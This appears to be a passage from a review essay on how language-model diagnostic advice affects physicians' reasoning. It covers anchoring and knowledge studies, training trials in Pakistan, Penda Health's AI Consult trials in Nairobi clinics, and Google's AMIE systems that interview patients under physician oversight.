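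Norman thinks the main problem is that physicians don't know enough about the diseases in question. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, treats knowledge as central to diagnostic skill. Supporters of this view point out that people usually identify biases after an error, when knowing the outcome affects their judgement. In one experiment, experts in diagnostic error looked for biases in accounts of how a clinician had worked up a case. They agreed very little on which biases were present, and found twice as many when the diagnosis turned out to be wrong, although the reasoning was identical. In several other experiments, telling people to be careful and thorough made them no more accurate than telling them to go quickly.

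In the best experiment on this question, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues gave physicians more knowledge and then tried to mislead them (*‘Immunising’ physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, 2020). The physicians were 91 residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals. Each spent two hours on cases of either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. They filled in tables much like the one for chest pain, marked the findings that separate one disease from another, and compared their tables with those of experts.

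A week later, each resident read a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis, supposedly for another study. They then diagnosed three cases that resembled bowel disease and three that resembled hepatitis, all of which had other causes. The earlier reading might therefore lead each resident to misdiagnose three of the cases but should not affect the other three.

| Average score, from 0 to 1 | Had studied these diseases | Had studied the other group |
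|---|---|---|
| After reading a misleading case | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Without a misleading case | 0.41 | 0.36 |

All the residents had practised the same procedure, but it protected them only on the diseases they had studied. If they had learned a general habit of careful thinking, practice on jaundice should have helped with diarrhoea too. This result supports Norman's position. However, misleading cases clearly did harm, since residents who had not studied the relevant diseases scored 12 points lower after reading one. Mamede and colleagues accept that bias contributes to errors and argue that knowledge of specific diseases counteracts it.

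Both explanations can be partly right, but they lead to different predictions about writing a differential first. If biased thinking is the main problem, writing first should help with almost any disease, because it makes physicians think before the model's answer influences them. If missing knowledge is the main problem, writing first should help only physicians who know which findings separate the likely diseases. A physician who doesn't know that a torn aorta can lower the blood pressure in one arm will write "heart attack", read "acute coronary syndrome" and see no conflict. A physician who does know this may notice that the low pressure doesn't fit the model's answer, whether they write before or after reading it.

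The kind of bias could also matter. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* suggests that a delay, or a request for several hypotheses, may be enough to reduce anchoring. Reducing confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes, often requires a deliberate search for contrary evidence. A quick written list might therefore keep a physician from anchoring on the model's top suggestion, but do little for one who has accepted a diagnosis and reads every finding as support for it.

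Studies show that experience helps physicians resist wrong advice from AI, but less than one might expect from the knowledge view. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammogram experiment in which wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of moderately experienced radiologists from 81 to 25 percent, almost as large a fall as among beginners. Only the very experienced radiologists did noticeably better.

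A variation on the Brazilian experiment could test the predictions directly. Researchers would replace the misleading case with a wrong suggestion from a model and have a random half of each group write a differential before seeing the suggestion. If writing first helped only the residents who had studied the relevant diseases, that would strongly support the knowledge view.

### Physicians trained to use a model

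AI training teaches physicians about the tool rather than the disease. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* is often cited as the more hopeful of the two Pakistani trials. The researchers trained 60 physicians, then randomly gave half of them access to a language model along with ordinary references. Of the 58 who finished, those with the model scored 27.5 percentage points higher after adjustment, with a plausible range of 22.8 to 32.2. They took about ten minutes per case, no longer than the others.

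This is far more than the two-point gain in Goh's trial, whose US physicians had received no training. The trial in Pakistan measured how much the model helped trained physicians, but it couldn't measure the effect of the training because all 60 physicians took the course. The Pakistani physicians without the model also scored far lower than their counterparts in Goh's trial, which left much more room for improvement. To measure the effect of training, researchers would have to randomise physicians to take the course or not, as well as to use the model or not.

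Even after training, physicians using the model scored 11.5 points below the model alone (5.5 to 17.5). They evidently still rejected, overlooked or failed to ask for some of what it could have provided. In the same group's trial with planted errors, physicians with AI training still scored lower when some of the recommendations were wrong.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, tried a much shorter form of training with 185 second-year medical students. After a lecture on what AI can and can't do, the students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94.

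One student in seven did worse after consulting the chatbot, despite having heard the lecture and written a ranking first. Every student did both, so it is unclear whether either step kept others from doing worse. A lower score may mean only that a student moved the right diagnosis down the list. Students with the lowest initial scores improved the most, but some of them would probably have improved on a second attempt anyway.

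Students whose answers improved and students whose answers got worse both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence. The ratings are weak evidence for this, because a student who changed an answer after reading the AI's reply would be right to call it influential even if the change made the answer worse. Asking students how confident they were that each change was correct would have tested this better.

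### Better use of good advice without better judgement

A course in using a language model can teach physicians to write clearer prompts, include more of the case and ask follow-up questions, which makes the model's answers better or easier to obtain. Physicians who see the model succeed during the course may also become more willing to follow it. But the course doesn't teach them which findings distinguish an aortic dissection from a heart attack, so they may accept more wrong suggestions along with the right ones.

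The invented models from the earlier calculation show how a course could raise physicians' accuracy and still make them more likely to accept a model's errors. *a* is the rate at which physicians accept right suggestions, and *b* is the rate for wrong ones. Before the course, both have the values used earlier for physicians who write their own differential first. In the second row, the course makes physicians more willing to accept suggestions but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In the third, they accept more right suggestions and no more wrong ones.

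| Effect of a course (invented) | *a* | *b* | Right out of 100, strong model | Right out of 100, weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.45 | 0.20 | 83.0 | 77.8 |
| More willing to accept | 0.65 | 0.37 | 86.2 | 77.4 |
| Better at judging | 0.65 | 0.20 | 87.0 | 80.8 |

With the strong model, greater willingness to switch adds about three right diagnoses per 100 patients, although harmful switches nearly double, from 1 to 1.85. In a trial that measured only average scores, the course would look successful. With the weaker model, the same change slightly lowers accuracy. Only better judgement clearly helps with both models, and a trial can't detect it unless physicians see both right and wrong suggestions.

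Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, propose teaching physicians about a diagnostic program much as they learn about a drug. A prescriber need not know how to make a medicine but must know when it is unsafe. Physicians would learn which patients the program was tested on, where it is known to fail, and how to judge whether their own patient resembles those in the tests. They argue that the objection to bias courses does not apply to this training, because the knowledge is specific and examiners can test it.

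Hanhart and Zohar's main example is software that checks photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes. Such a program has one task and does not change after approval. A general language model answers questions about every disease, and its developer may replace it within months, so a list of its known failures would be longer and go out of date sooner. Hanhart and Zohar make a conceptual argument and do not report a trial of the teaching they propose.

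They also want trainees to record their own reading before seeing the program's output, with a supervisor settling any disagreement. Their main reason is that trainees who never diagnose unaided may never acquire a standard for judging a program. By this argument, writing first is worthwhile during training even if it makes no difference to the current patient, because it builds the knowledge that the Brazilian residents needed to resist a misleading case.

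A course could combine these ideas by having residents fill in a reflection table for a case, read a model's answer that might be right or wrong, decide whether to change their diagnosis, and then compare their table with an expert's. Feedback on the answer alone may not be enough, since it did not obviously make the participants in Choudhury's pilot more careful. The expert's table would also show residents which finding they should have noticed.

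But such knowledge covers only the diseases in the exercise. Mamede and colleagues needed two hours for each group of diseases, tested the benefit after only one week, and expect physicians to need repeated practice to keep it. At that rate, the 20 hours the Pakistani physicians spent learning about AI would cover ten common complaints once each.

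## Use in clinics and with systems that interview patients

In a trial, a researcher can require physicians to write their own differential before they see the model's, though some physicians in Everett's trial still skipped steps. In a clinic, usually nobody checks, so a physician with a full waiting room can paste the notes into a chatbot and read its list before forming a view.

Clinicians are most likely to keep drafting their own differential before consulting a model if doing so adds no work. They already write notes on every patient, and software can treat those notes as the draft. Penda Health, a company that runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, built a tool that does this.

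### A model that checks the clinician's notes

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a one-year internship. The first version of the tool, in 2024, commented on a case only when the clinician clicked a button. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used this version in about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice.

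The second version, AI Consult, runs automatically. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the history, the diagnosis or the medication, the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o. A green tick means the model found no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to open. A red alert covers the screen until the clinician acknowledges it, but the clinician can still leave the entry unchanged. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits the tool with helping her act on it. A specialist confirmed a heart problem.

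At first, Penda ran the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Clinicians may find it harder to give up a diagnosis they have told a patient than one they have only typed.

From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The abstract gives the number of visits as 39,849, although the totals for the two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know about the tool, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. These are the results after the first month:

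| Type of error in the notes | Relative reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% (22 to 41) | 11 |
| Tests | 10% (1 to 19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7 to 24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7 to 18) | 14 |

The figures imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 35 percent of visits without the tool and 29 percent with it, and treatment errors in about 57 and 49 percent, respectively.

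Some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. By the end of the study, clinicians with AI Consult typically wrote about 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 for those without it. A clinician who had always asked about allergies but never recorded the answer would seem to make fewer errors after starting to write it down. That could help explain why errors in the history fell most. Raters also often disagreed about whether a diagnosis was wrong. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

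The colours were only a rough guide to errors. Raters found a diagnostic error in 46 percent of visits where the model's last response on the diagnosis was red, and in 21 percent where it was green. A clinician who treats the green tick as a second opinion would be wrong about one time in five. The model also read the clinician's diagnosis before responding, and Korom and colleagues did not test whether it would have reached a different diagnosis from the history alone.

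### How clinicians' behaviour changed

At first, clinicians using AI Consult left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about the same rate as in the comparison group, where the software generated alerts but did not display them. Part of the reason was that the software was slow, so some alerts arrived late or not at all. Penda fixed the delays, had respected colleagues coach the others, and sent clinicians their own rates of unresolved alerts and their rank among peers. The rate then fell to 20 percent with AI Consult and stayed at about 40 percent without it.

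The benefit seemed to depend on this effort. In the first month, AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by an estimated 6 percent, but the plausible range included no effect. A hospital that installs a similar tool and leaves clinicians to use it on their own might get a result closer to the first month's.

But ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts could push them to change correct decisions. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections, even after noting that the patient could not keep medicine down. A clinician who is right in such a case still gets a worse ranking for not following the alert. Korom and colleagues did not report how often clinicians changed a correct decision after a mistaken alert.

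Clinicians' first entries also seemed to improve. The share of visits in which the model's first response in any category was red fell from 45 to 35 percent with AI Consult, and stayed between 45 and 50 percent without it. Korom and colleagues interpret this as clinicians learning to avoid common mistakes. This is mildly reassuring about deskilling, because these clinicians still wrote something of their own before each comment. But they may also have learned what to write to avoid red responses, and ten weeks is a short time for skills to decline.

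### A later trial of patients' outcomes

Better notes matter to patients only if they lead to better care. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial in which 103 of Penda's clinical officers were randomly assigned to work with or without AI Consult. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures over 14 days. A failure was a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to more advanced care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

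Treatment failed in 2.2 percent of patients with AI Consult and 2.0 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (plausible range 0.55 to 1.08). The trial therefore did not show a benefit, but it was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate and could have missed a smaller effect. Expert reviewers did judge the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes appropriate more often with AI Consult.

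The trial also provides the best evidence on how clinicians in ordinary practice respond when a model objects to what they have written. Reviewers examined 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought the clinician's choice was justified in only 284.

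Red alerts roughly correspond to the disagreements between clinician and model in the earlier calculation, although some concern a missing measurement rather than a diagnosis. On that reading, M was far larger than C in these clinics, and patients had more to lose from ignored good advice than from accepted bad advice. More experienced physicians might have a larger C. The totals don't separate clinicians' responses to good advice from their responses to bad advice, so neither uptake rate can be calculated from them.

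Neither Penda study had a group of clinicians who saw suggestions before writing anything, so the studies can't show whether a different order would have worked better. But clinicians wrote first in thousands of busy consultations, which shows that this order is workable if the writing is already part of their job.

### Time pressure and token answers

Visits with AI Consult took a median of 16.4 minutes in Korom's study, compared with 13.0 without it. Most of the extra time came in visits where clinicians revised their entries repeatedly. In Agweyu's trial, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. That trial used no incentives to make clinicians act on the alerts, which may be why the alerts added so little time. In Everett's trial, writing a separate differential took about a minute per case. That is less than the extra time Penda's clinicians spent in Korom's study, but it would still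 be a significant addition to an 11-minute visit.

Time pressure can also lead clinicians to write a draft only after they have acted. Some of Penda's clinicians were used to writing their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicine, by which time advice came too late. Penda had to coach them to write during the visit.

Software that hides the model's list until the physician types a differential can check that text was entered, but not how much thought went into it. A hurried physician can type "heart attack" and read on. None of these clinic studies measured how often this happens. The nearest evidence comes from the nephrology trial, where physicians who knew that help was coming gave weaker first answers than colleagues who worked alone, and from Penda's red alerts, which clinicians had to acknowledge but could then ignore.

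A hospital could check whether physicians are writing differentials only as a formality by using a comparison group, as Penda did. On randomly chosen days, it would tell physicians that the model was unavailable but still ask them for a written differential. If their differentials were clearly better on those days, they were probably writing carelessly when they expected the model's help.

### Systems that interview the patient

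In all the arrangements described so far, a person questions the patient. In a diagnostic dialogue system, a language model does this too. The patient describes the problem to the model, which asks follow-up questions and produces a history and a differential.

Google's AMIE, which McDuff and colleagues tested as an aid on written cases, can also interview patients. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how one version does this. It begins with broad questions about the complaint and the patient's medical history. Once it has enough information for a first differential, it asks questions that help to separate the leading diagnoses, and it updates the differential after each reply. Finally, it summarises what the patient has said and invites corrections.

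The best-known test of AMIE is *Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (2024), which *Nature* published in 2025. Actors playing patients each had two text conversations of up to 20 minutes about the same case, one with AMIE and one with a primary care physician. The order was random, and the actors did not know which was which. AMIE was better than the physicians at diagnosis, but physicians don't normally consult by typing, as Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) point out in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*.

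A pilot in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) suggests that typing may hold physicians back. In text conversations, an automated rater gave AMIE 78 percent for history-taking and physicians 58 percent. When both could speak, both scored 78 percent. With video, AMIE scored nine points higher, but the pilot was too small to show a clear difference.

### A history that the model has shaped

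Systems that interview patients reverse the clinician-first order more fully than a chatbot that reads the physician's notes, because the physician starts from a history that the model collected while testing its own diagnostic hypotheses. If AMIE's leading diagnosis for the man with chest pain had been a heart attack, it might have asked about his left arm and his cholesterol but not about how the pain began. The physician would see a long, orderly history with no sign that that question was missing.

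Brodeur and colleagues found a pattern in AMIE's working notes that they compare to premature closure in physicians. AMIE became more confident as its conversations went on, whether or not its final differential was right. Asking more questions improved the differential when AMIE was on the right track, but not when it was on the wrong one.

Vedadi and colleagues tested whether a physician can catch such problems afterwards. They used a version called g-AMIE, which is not allowed to give patients a diagnosis or recommend treatment. After the interview, it writes a note with the history, a differential and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient. An experienced primary care physician then edits the documents and either sends the message or asks to see the patient.

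Actors presented 60 cases to g-AMIE, to a group of early-career physicians, and to a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Both groups worked under the same restrictions as g-AMIE. g-AMIE covered 64 percent of the warning signs that the case writers considered important, compared with 40 percent for the early-career physicians and 52 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. With the overseeing physicians' review, g-AMIE's leading diagnosis was right in 82 percent of cases, compared with 53 and 63 percent for the two groups.

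Physician review did little to improve g-AMIE's diagnoses. The overseeing physicians' edits improved its differential in four of the 60 cases and worsened it in 13. Edits to the other two groups' work improved the differential in 12 and 10 cases. The overseeing physicians were not told who had done each interview, so distrust of AI does not easily explain the difference, though g-AMIE's longer notes may have revealed which interviews it had done. g-AMIE's differentials were also better before the edits, which left less room to improve them and more room to make them worse.

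Independent raters thought the overseeing physician made a good final decision in only half of the g-AMIE cases. In another 43 percent, they thought the physician failed to edit the message to the patient properly. The physicians had no training in this kind of review and could not question the patient themselves, so they might do better in practice.

Reviewing a case took about 60 percent as long as a full text consultation in the earlier AMIE study. Physicians found the editing mentally demanding. Requiring them to write a differential before reading g-AMIE's would use up some of the time saved.

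### A first test in a Boston clinic

Brodeur and colleagues studied AMIE in a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred adults with urgent but not emergency problems exchanged text messages with AMIE up to five days before their appointments, while a physician watched for safety problems. Patients received possible diagnoses from AMIE, and their clinicians received the transcript and a summary before the visit. Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded the study.

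AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis for 90 percent of the 98 patients who kept their appointments and ranked it first for 56 percent. Raters who did not know which differentials were AMIE's judged them about as good as the clinicians'. But neither comparison was fully independent of AMIE, because the clinicians could read its list before writing their own, and in 52 of the 98 cases the eventual diagnosis was a judgement made without a confirming test. If AMIE influenced some of those judgements, its accuracy would look higher than it was.

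Clinicians returned 60 questionnaires about individual visits. In 16 of them, they said they had not had a chance to read the material, partly because staff had to send it by email. For 57 percent of the other 44 visits, they thought the material had definitely or probably changed what they did. The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether those changes helped. In interviews, clinicians said their work had shifted from gathering information to verifying it. The physicians who supervised the chats warned that clinicians might anchor on AMIE's diagnoses.

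### Restoring an independent opinion

The simplest remedy is to have the physician read the transcript and write a differential before seeing the model's assessment. Neither AMIE study tested this. In Vedadi's study, physicians saw the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. In Boston, the transcript included AMIE's diagnoses, so the clinic would have had to cut the transcript off before they appeared.

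The transcript would at least expose mistakes in the model's summary. In one of Vedadi's cases, g-AMIE's note left out pain in the upper right abdomen and, partly for that reason, rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A physician who had already read about the pain could catch the mistake, but one who read the note first might find its reasoning sound.

The transcript can't show answers to questions the model never asked. To find those gaps, the physician could begin with only the patient's age and complaint, list the conditions to rule out, and then search the transcript for the answers needed to do so. For the man with chest pain, a physician who had listed dissection would look for how the pain began and notice if AMIE had not asked.

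A clinic could also use the model only to take the history, and withhold its differential from both patient and physician until after the examination. A randomised trial by Tao, Zhou and colleagues, on which Basu commented in *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, had a setting close to the one needed to test this. It assigned 2,069 patients to use a chatbot before seeing a specialist, with or without help from staff, or to use no chatbot. But the chatbot was used for preliminary diagnoses as well as the history, and no group received the history alone.

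Researchers could test the first remedy by adding just one group to Vedadi's design. Half of the overseeing physicians would see everything at once, and the other half would write a differential from the transcript before seeing g-AMIE's. The test would need enough cases in which g-AMIE was wrong, since it was right too often in the original study to show much about how well physicians resist its errors.

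### Patients who arrive with a model's diagnosis

Sometimes the patient has consulted a language model before the physician can decide whether to write a differential first. Almost a quarter of the Boston participants said they had used a chatbot for their own health. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* advises patients not to rely on public language models for diagnosis, but physicians will meet many who do.

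None of these studies measured how a patient's report of a model's diagnosis affects a physician's accuracy. A wrong diagnosis could do harm, as the wrong initial diagnosis did in the simulator trial described earlier. Physicians may be more sceptical of a patient's chatbot than of a colleague, in which case the chatbot's diagnosis would affect their accuracy less, whether it was right or wrong.

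Using a model can also change how patients tell their story. The Boston clinicians said that patients who had talked to AMIE gave clear, organised accounts, while those who had searched online often brought unrelated fragments. A clear account saves time when the model was right. But if the man with chest pain wrongly believes, after using a chatbot, that he has acid reflux, he may describe a burning feeling after meals and leave out the suitcase.

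If a patient has already asked a chatbot about his pain, the physician can still ask him to describe it from the beginning. The physician can then write a differential before asking what the chatbot told him. The patient's answer may include a diagnosis that the physician missed or explain what the patient is afraid of.
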